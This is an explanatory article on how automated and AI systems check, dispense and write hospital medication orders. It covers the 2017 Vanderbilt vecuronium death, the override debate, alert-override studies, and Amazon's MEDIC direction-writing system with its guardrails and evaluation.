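# AI in pharmacy, hospital and intensive care: how it is controlled and where a person must decide

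## How automated decisions enter hospital care

Hospitals and pharmacies automate parts of treatment. Software checks prescriptions for allergies and interactions, locked cabinets release drugs to nurses, pumps limit how fast a drug can run into a vein, and some ventilators and insulin pumps adjust themselves. Only some of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that have learned from data. Many of the others follow rules that pharmacists and engineers wrote. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists have to supervise both kinds, which is difficult for similar reasons. The machine is usually right, and it handles far more cases than a person can check carefully.

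### One antibiotic order, from prescription to bedside

In a hypothetical case, a doctor wants to give vancomycin, an intravenous antibiotic, to a 70-year-old woman with a serious infection. The dose and infusion rate both need care. The kidneys clear vancomycin and too much can damage them, while infusing it too fast can cause flushing and a fall in blood pressure. Between the doctor's decision and the infusion, software can advise, warn, block or act.

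The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record, the hospital's digital record of the patient, through which most orders and alerts pass. The order form *advises* by filling in a usual dose for the patient's weight. A checker then compares the order with her allergies, other drugs and latest kidney test, and it may *warn* or *block*. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a checker whose rules come from package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions. Its three levels of severity, from lowest to highest, are reminder, warning and mandatory. At the reminder level, the doctor sees a notice and can issue the prescription unchanged. At the warning level, the doctor must revise the prescription or record a reason for disagreeing.

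According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers hospitals in the United States and Finland, the pharmacist next checks each order against the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs, and reviews its dose, route, frequency and duration. US hospital inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before it is dispensed, with an exception when waiting could harm a critically ill patient. At this stage, an electronic health record function called autoverification can also approve orders that meet preset conditions without a pharmacist looking at each one.

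Some hospitals instead add human checks. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a process in which software screens the order first, and a reviewing pharmacist then separates true alerts from false ones before the order reaches the nurses. A dispensing pharmacist makes a third check, which can also catch errors that the software missed.

The pharmacy may mix the drug itself, and hospitals vary a good deal in how much a machine checks at that point. *Hospital pharmacies*, a Becker's Hospital Review digest of a 2023 survey of US hospital pharmacy directors by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), reports that 53.6% of hospitals scan barcodes to verify the ingredients of sterile preparations, 38.6% take pictures or video, and 7.7% verify the dose by weighing. About a third use no technology for the task.

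A nurse may also take the drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled drug store on the ward. The cabinet is usually set to block access to a drug until a pharmacist has approved the order, but a nurse can override the block. *Embracing technology in hospital pharmacy* reports from the same survey that 85.4% of hospitals have policies limiting overrides to emergencies, though the cabinet may still open for a nurse who breaks the policy. Hospitals also differ in how many characters a nurse must type to reach a drug outside the patient's approved list. Becker's figures show that about a third require five or more and the rest four or fewer, although a shorter entry can bring up more drugs with similar names.

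At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the bag, then programs a smart pump, an infusion pump that stores a library of drugs with limits for each. Suppose the bag contains 1 gram in 250 millilitres and should run over 100 minutes, or 150 millilitres an hour. If the nurse types 250, the dose would finish in an hour, and the pump might *warn* her with a soft limit, which she can override. If she types 1,500, the dose would finish in ten minutes, and a well-designed library would *block* the infusion with a hard limit, which she cannot override, so she has to enter another rate.

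Some hospitals connect infusion pumps and patient records in both directions, so that the order fills in the pump's settings and the pump sends data on the infusion back to the record. This removes most of the typing, but an error in the order can pass directly to the pump. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe a successful installation in a large Midwestern health system but judge that US hospitals in general have implemented the technology poorly.

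During the infusion, a bedside monitor *warns* if the patient's blood pressure falls. Over the following days, her record may flag a worsening kidney test, and a dosing program may *advise* a longer gap between doses because the drug level in her blood is high. The doctor changes the order, and the process starts again with the new order.

### The kinds of system

Five kinds of system recur in hospital care, and they differ in how much they leave to a person.

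- Decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the action to the clinician. The suggested vancomycin dose is an example.
- An alert is a form of decision support that arrives without anyone asking for it, such as the warning about the patient's kidneys.
- A gate holds an action back until someone satisfies a condition. The locked cabinet is a gate, and so is the pump's hard limit.
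- A closed-loop system is a device that measures the patient and changes the treatment itself, repeatedly, without a person approving each change. Nothing on the path of the vancomycin does this. An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and alters the dose every few minutes does. (Pharmacists also use "closed-loop" for a chain of electronic checks that follows a drug from order to bedside, which is a different thing.)
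- AI that issues a decision settles a case which a clinician would otherwise settle, for instance whether to renew a prescription, as in the trial that Utah began in 2026.

Whether a system learns from data is a separate question. A fixed rule might warn the prescriber if the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug. Somebody wrote the rule, a pharmacist can read it, and it gives the same answer to the same facts until somebody edits it. It fails in cases its writers did not foresee, or when the allergy list is out of date. Such rules need continuous maintenance, and the pre-audit scheme described above lets pharmacists apply to add missing rules and to change those that do not suit a ward's daily practice.

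Developers build a learning model from the records of many past patients whose outcomes they know. A program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model then scores new patients. Clinicians don't choose the weights, and reading them seldom explains a particular score. Many products combine a learning model with a fixed rule. For example, a model estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a rule sends an alert when that risk passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

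The kind of system is therefore a poor guide to the method it uses. Autoverification needs no AI to make a decision without a person, while a sophisticated learned model may only display a number.

### Four places of control

The regulator acts first, before a product is sold. If the product counts as a medical device, the regulator can demand evidence that it is safe and performs as its maker claims for a stated use. Some decision support falls outside these rules. Design matters at this stage because nobody at the bedside can add a safeguard that the maker left out. One safeguard is a fallback mode, a safe state that the device enters when it loses a sensor or cannot continue automatic control. For example, an insulin pump that loses its glucose signal returns to a preset background rate and sounds an alarm.

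Next, before the tool is used, the hospital decides whether to install it, tests it on its own patients if it has the means, and sets thresholds and limits. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the US government's health technology office, gives the most complete account of this work. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee or task force among those accountable for evaluation. The hospitals reported this themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and could answer "yes" after anything from a thorough local study to a brief look at the vendor's figures.

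Weak evaluation also does not seem to stop hospitals from buying more AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that, in 2024, hospitals with less robust evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI, the kind that writes text.

At the moment of decision, control lies with the clinician. It takes several forms:

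- Prior review means that a person approves each automated decision before it takes effect, as when a pharmacist confirms a computer-proposed dose reduction before the order changes.
- Escalation means that the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, as when renewal software sends a patient with a new symptom to a doctor.
- An override is a person's act of setting aside a limit, warning or block, as when a nurse takes adrenaline from the cabinet during a cardiac arrest before a pharmacist has seen the order.

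*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* proposes a detailed design for prior review. A language model, software that reads and writes text, would search cancer patients' notes for side effects and place each suspected case in a pharmacist's queue with the supporting passages. The pharmacist could accept, modify or dismiss the suggestion and would give a short reason, such as "wrong grade" or "not drug-related". The pharmacist would always have to confirm cases involving severe side effects, or drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose, before any order changed. Because the design is a proposal, the paper cannot show how carefully a busy pharmacist would read items late in a long queue.

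Retrospective review is a form of monitoring in which a person checks automated decisions after they have taken effect, either all of them or a sample. Every Monday, for example, a pharmacist might check 50 of the previous week's autoverified orders. This can reveal a pattern of errors, but it comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong dose. Monitoring is also used to detect drift, a change in a model's accuracy because patients, practice or data have changed since it was built. A sepsis model may drift when the laboratory changes the way it reports a blood test. Healthcare Dive reports that health systems need to monitor these tools continually because their performance can decline. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI did some monitoring or evaluation after installation, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models.

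### What an alert catches and what it misses

Sensitivity and positive predictive value measure most of an alert's usefulness at the bedside. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the alert identifies. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. In an invented example, a sepsis alert screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and fires at most once per patient.

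| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No alert | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert identifies 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 80%. Only 40 of its 200 alerts are correct, so its positive predictive value is 20%. Four in five alerts are false, even though the tool does not fire for most patients without sepsis.

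The alert's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends heavily on where the hospital uses it. Suppose the hospital used the same alert on wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. If its sensitivity and its rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis stayed the same, it would find 8 of the 10 and fire wrongly for about 167 other patients. The positive predictive value would drop to roughly 5%. A hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but it will usually miss more cases of sepsis.

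Both kinds of error can affect the judgment of the clinicians who are meant to correct them. The 160 false alerts contribute to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond to alarms more slowly or not at all because most of them need no action. A nurse who has answered six false alarms in a shift may finish another task before going to the seventh, which is real. The 10 missed patients are exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. A doctor who sees no alert might put off blood tests that she would otherwise have ordered at once.

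### How widely hospitals use these tools

The best figures come from surveys of US hospitals. They show what hospitals have installed, but not how often staff use it or how well it works.

Dispensing automation is close to universal. For the *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings*, Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) surveyed pharmacy directors at 1,497 general and children's hospitals in 2023, and 21.6% responded. Automated dispensing cabinets were the main way of distributing maintenance doses in 86.1% of hospitals, up from 74.5% in the 2020 edition of the survey. Only 2.2% had no cabinets, according to Almogaber. Autoverification was used in 73.4% of hospitals, but that figure does not measure the share of orders that went through without a pharmacist's review.

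Learned models are much rarer in the pharmacy itself. Schneider and colleagues found "advanced analytics", a category that includes AI and machine learning, in 5.7% of hospitals in 2023. The American Pharmacists Association's *ASHP releases latest workforce survey results* reports that in earlier editions of the survey the figure rose from 2.6% in 2020 to 4.0% in 2021 and 8.7% in 2022. The 2023 survey had only about 300 responses, so the fall from 8.7% to 5.7% could be due to chance. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message*, the next year's survey team still called growth "slower than anticipated".

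Looking at hospitals as a whole, however, Chang and colleagues estimated that 71% used predictive AI within the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, based on responses from 2,080 non-federal acute care hospitals. Their definition of predictive AI includes traditional statistical models as well as machine learning. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 86% had such tools, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

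The newest survey, from 2025, covers 2,203 hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI. The figure for predictive AI is 69% in the paper's table but 66% in its text. The paper also reports that 57% used predictive AI within the health record. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 71% from Chang and colleagues, because Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as non-use, while Chang and colleagues left those answers out.

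In the 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from recorded consultations and 70% to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness, while 41% used it to recommend treatments. "Agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on its own, was rarer still. The research firm KLAS interviewed 3,370 people at 1,742 healthcare organisations for a 2025 report, and, according to TechTarget's *KLAS*, 17 of them mentioned agentic AI and one organisation was actively using it.

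## Dispensing cabinets and the Vanderbilt death of 2017

To take a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, a nurse signs in and selects a patient. On a "profiled" cabinet, the usual safe arrangement, the screen then lists the drugs that a doctor has ordered for that patient and a pharmacist has approved. The nurse picks one, and only its drawer opens.

The override bypasses that list. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* says the override is meant for emergencies, when waiting for an order and a pharmacist's review could harm the patient, but that clinicians tend to regard it as routine. Once a nurse selects it, the screen shows every drug on the hospital's override list, including drugs not ordered for the patient. The cabinet no longer checks the drug against an order, so the nurse has to make that check.

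The dispensing cabinet is rule-based automation, not AI. It matches typed letters to drug names and opens drawers according to lists that hospital staff maintain, and it can't judge whether a request makes sense.

Hospitals have good reasons to use dispensing cabinets, which keep drugs close to patients and save time. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets, cites a Finnish study in which nurses spent on average 32 minutes less per eight-hour shift dispensing and preparing drugs.

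### How Charlene Murphey died

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving and waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward. Her doctors sent her for a PET scan, and she asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic.

The most detailed record of what happened next is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme. It contains the findings of an unannounced inspection for CMS, along with the hospital's reply.

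A doctor ordered 2 milligrams of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. From then on, a nurse could have taken the right drug from Murphey's own list without an override.

The radiology nurses declined to give the sedative because Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. Her ward sent RaDonda Vaught, who was helping colleagues across the unit and training a new nurse. Vaught told the inspectors she looked for Versed under Murphey's name and could not find it. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user chose otherwise, so typing "VE" did not bring up Versed, which it listed as midazolam. She switched to override, typed "VE" again while talking to the trainee, and took the first drug on the list.

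That drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors give it to patients on ventilators. The cabinet logged the drug's removal at 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist approved the sedative.

Vaught went past several warnings. According to the hospital's patient safety manager, an on-screen message said the drug was not on Murphey's list, and a red box said overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's red top was marked "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is also a powder that the nurse must dissolve, whereas Versed is a liquid. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* recounts that Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front.

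A barcode scan at the bedside might still have exposed the mistake. The system compares the scanned drug and wristband with the electronic order and warns of any mismatch. Vecuronium would not have matched an order for midazolam. Radiology had no barcode scanning, and the hospital had still not installed it when the inspectors visited in November 2018.

Vaught gave the injection and left for another task. A technician had asked Murphey's ward nurse whether Murphey would need monitoring, and the nurse had said no. Radiology staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A transport worker eventually found her unresponsive. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, half an hour after the vecuronium was removed from the cabinet. The team restarted her heart, but her doctors suspected severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. She died at 1:07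 the next morning, after they took her off the ventilator.

The lack of monitoring was a separate failure from the choice of drug. Midazolam can also suppress breathing, so somebody should have watched Murphey even if Vaught had brought the right vial. Hospital policy classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, meaning that errors in its use carry a heightened risk of serious harm, but the inspectors found no instructions on how to monitor patients after a dose. The policy required a pharmacist to review the order before anyone took such a drug from a cabinet, unless delay would harm the patient, but the cabinet's settings did not enforce this for vecuronium.

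### The prosecution

That afternoon, after a colleague noticed the name on the vial, Vaught told the doctors what she had done. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the hospital did not notify state or federal regulators as the law required. The death certificate gave a natural cause and did not mention vecuronium. The hospital dismissed Vaught and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the death in public.

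An anonymous tip eventually led to an inspection. CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December 2018 unless the hospital corrected the deficiencies, according to *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency accepted the hospital's plan on 29 November.

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence than reckless homicide. She faced up to eight years in prison. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation that May, and that her conviction would be erased if she completed it. The state had already revoked her nursing licence.

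The prosecution blamed a single careless nurse. It called the override reckless and argued that Vaught had ignored repeated warning signs, including that the drug was a powder rather than a liquid. Slow software did not stop her from reading the label, and it does not explain why she left a patient alone after giving what she believed was a sedative.

The defence answered that an honest mistake should not be a crime and that the hospital's failures had made this one possible. Vaught testified to the nursing board that a 2017 upgrade of the electronic health record had caused long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution confirmed the delays and the use of overrides. Vaught also said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, according to Becker's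 Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread.

Michael Cohen, president emeritus of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent drug errors, and a former president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys both described overrides as common practice (Advisory Board, 2022). If overrides were that common, using one is weak evidence of recklessness. Routine use also weakens the on-screen warning, because a nurse who sees the same red box when she fetches a bag of fluid may stop reading it. The prosecution had a stronger argument about the vial and the lack of monitoring. The cabinet's log also undermines delay as an excuse for this override, since it shows the sedative was already available.

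The hospital was partly to blame, however one judges Vaught. A state investigator testified that the Tennessee health department believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", yet the department did not discipline it. The investigator said this was because a department lawyer thought discipline required gross negligence. Punishing the nurse did not change the cabinet's settings. Ten months after the death, the inspectors asked a pharmacist to type "RO" into the same unit's cabinet, and a drawer opened with three vials of rocuronium, another paralysing drug, inside.

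Many nurses objected to the prosecution because of its likely effect on other nurses. AORN (2022), the association of operating-room nurses, asked how many would still report their own mistakes. If they stop, hospitals will learn less about the faults that cause errors. A drop in reporting is plausible, but AORN did not measure one. One nurse told KFF Health News that she would no longer override the cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if that delayed a patient's care. Fear of prosecution could therefore make nurses hesitate in the emergencies the override is meant for.

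### Changes to cabinets and barcode checks

The hospital removed vecuronium from its override list on 1 March 2018, which replaced a soft limit on that drug with a hard one. It kept rocuronium on the list because doctors may need it immediately to put in a breathing tube, and it judged that delay was a greater risk to patients than access.

After the inspection, the hospital also changed how nurses find the paralysing drugs that remain in its dispensing cabinets. Under the plan of correction that CMS accepted, each drug's name now begins with "Paralyzing Agent". To reach one by override, a nurse must type "PARA", which brings up only the hospital's four paralysing drugs. A nurse looking for a sedative has no reason to type those letters. The screen also displays a warning that the drug stops breathing and that the patient must be on a ventilator.

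The plan also requires staff to make an independent double check of paralysing drugs and calls for clearer rules on monitoring during and after treatment. The hospital promised regular reports on overrides and, for three months, a weekly review of five randomly chosen patient records from each unit. Most of these steps began as the hospital submitted the plan, so the document cannot show whether they reduced errors.

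ISMP's *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019) call for profiled cabinets and monitoring of overrides. ISMP also advised hospitals to require at least the first five letters of a drug's name in an override search. Vaught could not have brought up vecuronium by typing "VERSE", and even three letters would have been enough to separate the two names.

Manufacturers responded slowly. According to ISMP's *Call to Action*, published in 2024, Omnicell introduced a setting to require one to five letters in a search in 2019, and BD Pyxis added one for three to five letters in 2022. Hospitals must turn on these settings themselves. By 2023, only about a third of US hospitals required five letters or more, according to the survey figures above.

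The rule can also cause problems. In an emergency, a nurse may misspell a long name, or forget the rule and conclude that the cabinet does not hold the drug. Five letters may also be too few. ISMP cites a 2024 study by Flynn, Mieure and Myers that compared the names in real hospital drug lists. Hydroxychloroquine, used for malaria and lupus, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, share their first seven letters. Among high-alert drugs, the longest overlap in each list ranged from three to ten letters and was most often six. ISMP therefore wants cabinets to keep requiring letters until only one name remains.

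It also recommends asking the nurse why she needs the drug. Before releasing a paralysing drug, for instance, the cabinet could require the nurse to confirm that the patient is on a ventilator. Murphey was breathing on her own, so an honest answer would have exposed the error. This seems a better safeguard than a general warning because the nurse has to think about that particular patient.

There is little evidence that these cabinet settings prevent harm. Flynn and colleagues measured overlap between names, not errors by nurses, and ISMP gives no error rates from before and after the five-letter rule. Research on cabinets as a whole is also inconclusive. In *Impact assessment of an automated drug-dispensing system in a tertiary hospital*, de-Carvalho, Alvim-Borges and Toscano (2017) tested a cabinet in a critical care unit in São Paulo. Reported adverse events fell, but the numbers were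 small and the change was not statistically significant. Reported events can also fall because staff stop reporting them, even if care has not improved.

The evidence for barcode checks is better. They are made at the last step before the patient receives the drug, where few errors are otherwise caught. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites earlier research in which scanning combined with an electronic drug chart reduced non-timing administration errors by 41% and potential harm from drugs by 51%. The later *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, which draws on four systematic reviews, reports that scanning may reduce errors of drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors, and that results vary considerably between studies.

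The variation may depend on how hospitals install and use the scanners. The scan protects patients only where there is a scanner and nurses use it as intended. It also needs an order to compare with the drug. In an emergency the order may not yet be in the record, so the scan is less useful in some of the situations that most justify an override.

### Whether to abolish overrides

Murphey's death looks like a strong argument for abolishing overrides. She was not having an emergency when Vaught went to the cabinet, and a pharmacist had already approved her sedative. If the cabinet had not released vecuronium, Vaught would have had to search again or call the pharmacy, and the scan might have started late or been moved to another day.

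When a patient suddenly cannot breathe, however, a doctor may need a paralysing drug within moments to place a breathing tube, and a pharmacist's review could take too long. If hospitals abolished overrides, they would have to keep emergency drugs somewhere else, perhaps in an unlocked kit, and could lose the cabinet's warnings and its record of who took what.

Software failures are harder to deal with because they can make overrides routine. If orders do not reach the cabinet, banning overrides would keep nurses from drugs that doctors have properly prescribed. But if overrides stay open for weeks, staff learn to ignore the warnings that come with them. In The Hospitalist's *Are all medical errors now crimes?*, Jane Barnsteiner argues that Vanderbilt should have introduced its new record system in one area and fixed the faults there before extending it. She attributes the repeated daily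 overrides to the hospital-wide launch. A hospital that sees overrides rise should therefore look for a fault in its software or staffing before blaming its nurses.

Keeping a short override list is better than abolishing overrides. The list should contain drugs that patients may need before a pharmacist can act, and staff should have to answer a specific question about the patient before removing the most dangerous ones. When software fails, the hospital needs a temporary procedure, such as having a pharmacist check orders by hand, on the ward or by telephone. Someone should also review overrides afterwards. At another US hospital, federal inspectors examined the records of 27 patients and found no system to monitor or prevent the removal of large doses of sedatives and opioids by override.

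## Software that checks and writes medication orders

Doctors also routinely override alerts on the prescribing screen. A conventional checker alerts the doctor when drugs interact, meaning one changes the effect of the other, or when a dose is outside the limits for the patient's age, weight or kidney function. The doctor can usually dismiss an alert by picking a reason.

### How often doctors override alerts

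*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors later read a sample of patient records and judged whether each override was appropriate. Overriding a drug interaction alert might be appropriate, for example, if the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble.

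| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals switch on different alerts and reviewers use different criteria. In two of the intensive care studies, doctors overrode about 87% and 92% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study and 82% appropriate in the other.

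A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant when checked against patients' records. These alerts were for 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the figure for all alerts was probably higher.

Overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys are more worrying. According to *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts, and reviewers considered only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary dip in kidney function. Consistent with alert fatigue, the 40 prescribers who received almost half of the alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average.

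Removing unimportant alerts helps, but prescribers still override many of those that remain. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened their interaction alerts in this way, and prescribers accepted only 40%. Reviewers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 28.5% exposed patients to the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% to the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked for actual harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

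Checking software stops far more prescriptions when it interrupts the doctor more firmly. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that the Chinese hospital checker described earlier, which has three levels of severity, stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that set off a warning and only 1% of those that set off a reminder. Reminders made up about 42% of all alerts. Doctors read or clicked past more than 52,000 of them, which led to 517 changes. The high rate for mandatory alerts does not prove that those alerts were right, because a block also stops correct prescriptions.

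### Alerts for unusual orders

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes anomaly screening, in which a program learns from past records which orders are likely for which patients, then flags a new order if it is very unlikely for that patient. The program doesn't need a list of forbidden combinations. For example, it might question a diabetes drug for someone with no diabetes diagnosis and normal blood sugar.

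The alerts seem fairly accurate. When researchers checked alerts from MedAware, a commercial anomaly-detection system, against patients' charts, about three-quarters were valid, and 75% of those were clinically useful, or roughly 56% of all alerts. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review of such studies, includes a prospective evaluation in which 85% of alerts were clinically valid and 80% useful.

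These figures describe only the alerts that fired. They do not measure sensitivity, because reviewers did not search the unflagged orders for errors. Another study in the review estimated sensitivity at 90% and positive predictive value at 61% on its own test data.

The errors an anomaly model can detect depend first on the data it receives. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues, 2021) describes models for 21 drugs, one per drug, built from prescriptions at a Japanese university hospital. Each model used only the patient's age and weight and the dose. It could flag an adult dose ordered for a small child. But such a model would not flag a vancomycin dose that was normal for a 70-year-old woman's age and weight, even if her kidneys were failing.

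More data would fix that problem but not all others. If doctors at a hospital habitually prescribe an antibiotic for too long, the model learns that the long course is normal. An order entered in the wrong patient's record may also look normal if the two patients have similar illnesses. Conversely, a patient with a rare disease may need a treatment that rarely appears in the training data, which will trigger a false alert. Anomaly screening therefore works better alongside fixed rules than in place of them.

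### How Amazon's MEDIC writes directions

MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") drafts the directions that tell a patient how to take a drug, whereas rules and anomaly models check what somebody else has written. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe how they built MEDIC and tested it at Amazon Pharmacy, an online pharmacy in the United States.

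Doctors often send prescription directions in abbreviations, jargon or free text. A pharmacy technician retypes them in standard English, and a pharmacist checks the typed version, the drug and possible interactions. If the pharmacist finds an error, the prescription goes back for correction. Pharmacies call such an error a near miss because it has not reached the patient.

MEDIC drafts the technician's version in three stages:

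1. Hundreds of fixed rules clean up the doctor's text, for instance by expanding abbreviations and correcting typing errors.
2. A small language model labels the parts. In "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain", it labels the verb (take), dose (one tablet), route (by mouth), frequency (once daily) and extra information (for pain). It copies what the doctor wrote, including any mistake.
3. Fixed rules put the parts in a standard order and fill some gaps from a drug catalogue, which might specify "chew" rather than "take" for a particular tablet.

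The language model labels the parts of each direction and never composes a sentence, so it is unlikely to invent a dose. To train it, pharmacy specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions, and the developers recombined the labelled parts into 10,000 artificial ones. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 parts, but this test was easy because the directions came from the same patterns and vocabulary as the training set.

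Five fixed rules, which the developers call guardrails, can then stop MEDIC from suggesting anything. It stays silent if:

- a part conflicts with the drug catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet;
- any part has more than one value, as in "one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime";
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one;
- there is no frequency;
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

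The technician then has to write the directions without a suggestion. MEDIC also compares what the technician types with the doctor's original and flags any part that differs.

### What the tests of MEDIC found

Reviewers first examined suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. A text-writing model trained on 1.5 million Amazon directions made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. The best version of Claude, a general-purpose language model, made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC, even when given ten examples. One of Claude's errors was an extra bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been lethal. Claude and similar models have changed greatly since then, so that ratio does not show how 2026 models would perform.

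MEDIC's guardrails stopped it from making a suggestion in roughly 20% of cases. In the rest, the text-writing model made about 40% fewer errors than MEDIC. It did worse overall because it also answered the difficult cases, which MEDIC left to a person, and its answers to those were highly confident but often wrong. On errors of dose and frequency alone, the two systems did not differ significantly.

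Amazon then deployed MEDIC in place of an older system. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted more suggestions and made fewer edits to those they accepted. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could explain part of the fall. Pais and colleagues also withheld the underlying error rates as confidential, so readers cannot work out how many near misses MEDIC prevented.

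A fall in near misses is also ambiguous, because an error counts as a near miss only if a pharmacist catches it. If pharmacists came to trust MEDIC and read its directions less closely, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients. Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients to rule this out.

The flagging function caught 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had found. It performed differently in live use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to human behaviour, system limitations and poor data. The study left out directions with several doses or frequencies, which make up under 2% of the total but carry a higher risk.

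### A weekly drug taken every day

Directions can be well written and still be dangerous. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis usually take once a week. A doctor writes "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly", but this becomes "take 20 mg by mouth once daily" in the pharmacy's version. The patient would take 140 mg a week instead of 20 mg. That dose can cause a severe shortage of blood cells and can be fatal.

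The wrong sentence has one verb, one dose, one route and one frequency, so the guardrails against missing or duplicate parts would not stop it. Another check might catch it, depending on who or what made the mistake. The table applies MEDIC's published design to three hypothetical versions of the error.

| Source of the error | MEDIC compares the typed directions with the doctor's order | Pharmacist compares the two | Fixed rule blocks daily methotrexate |
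|---|---|---|---|
| Technician types "daily" | Catches it | Catches it if careful | Catches it |
| MEDIC misreads "weekly" as "daily" | Probably misses it | Catches it if careful | Catches it |
| Doctor orders "daily" by mistake | Misses it | Misses it without questioning the order itself | Catches it |

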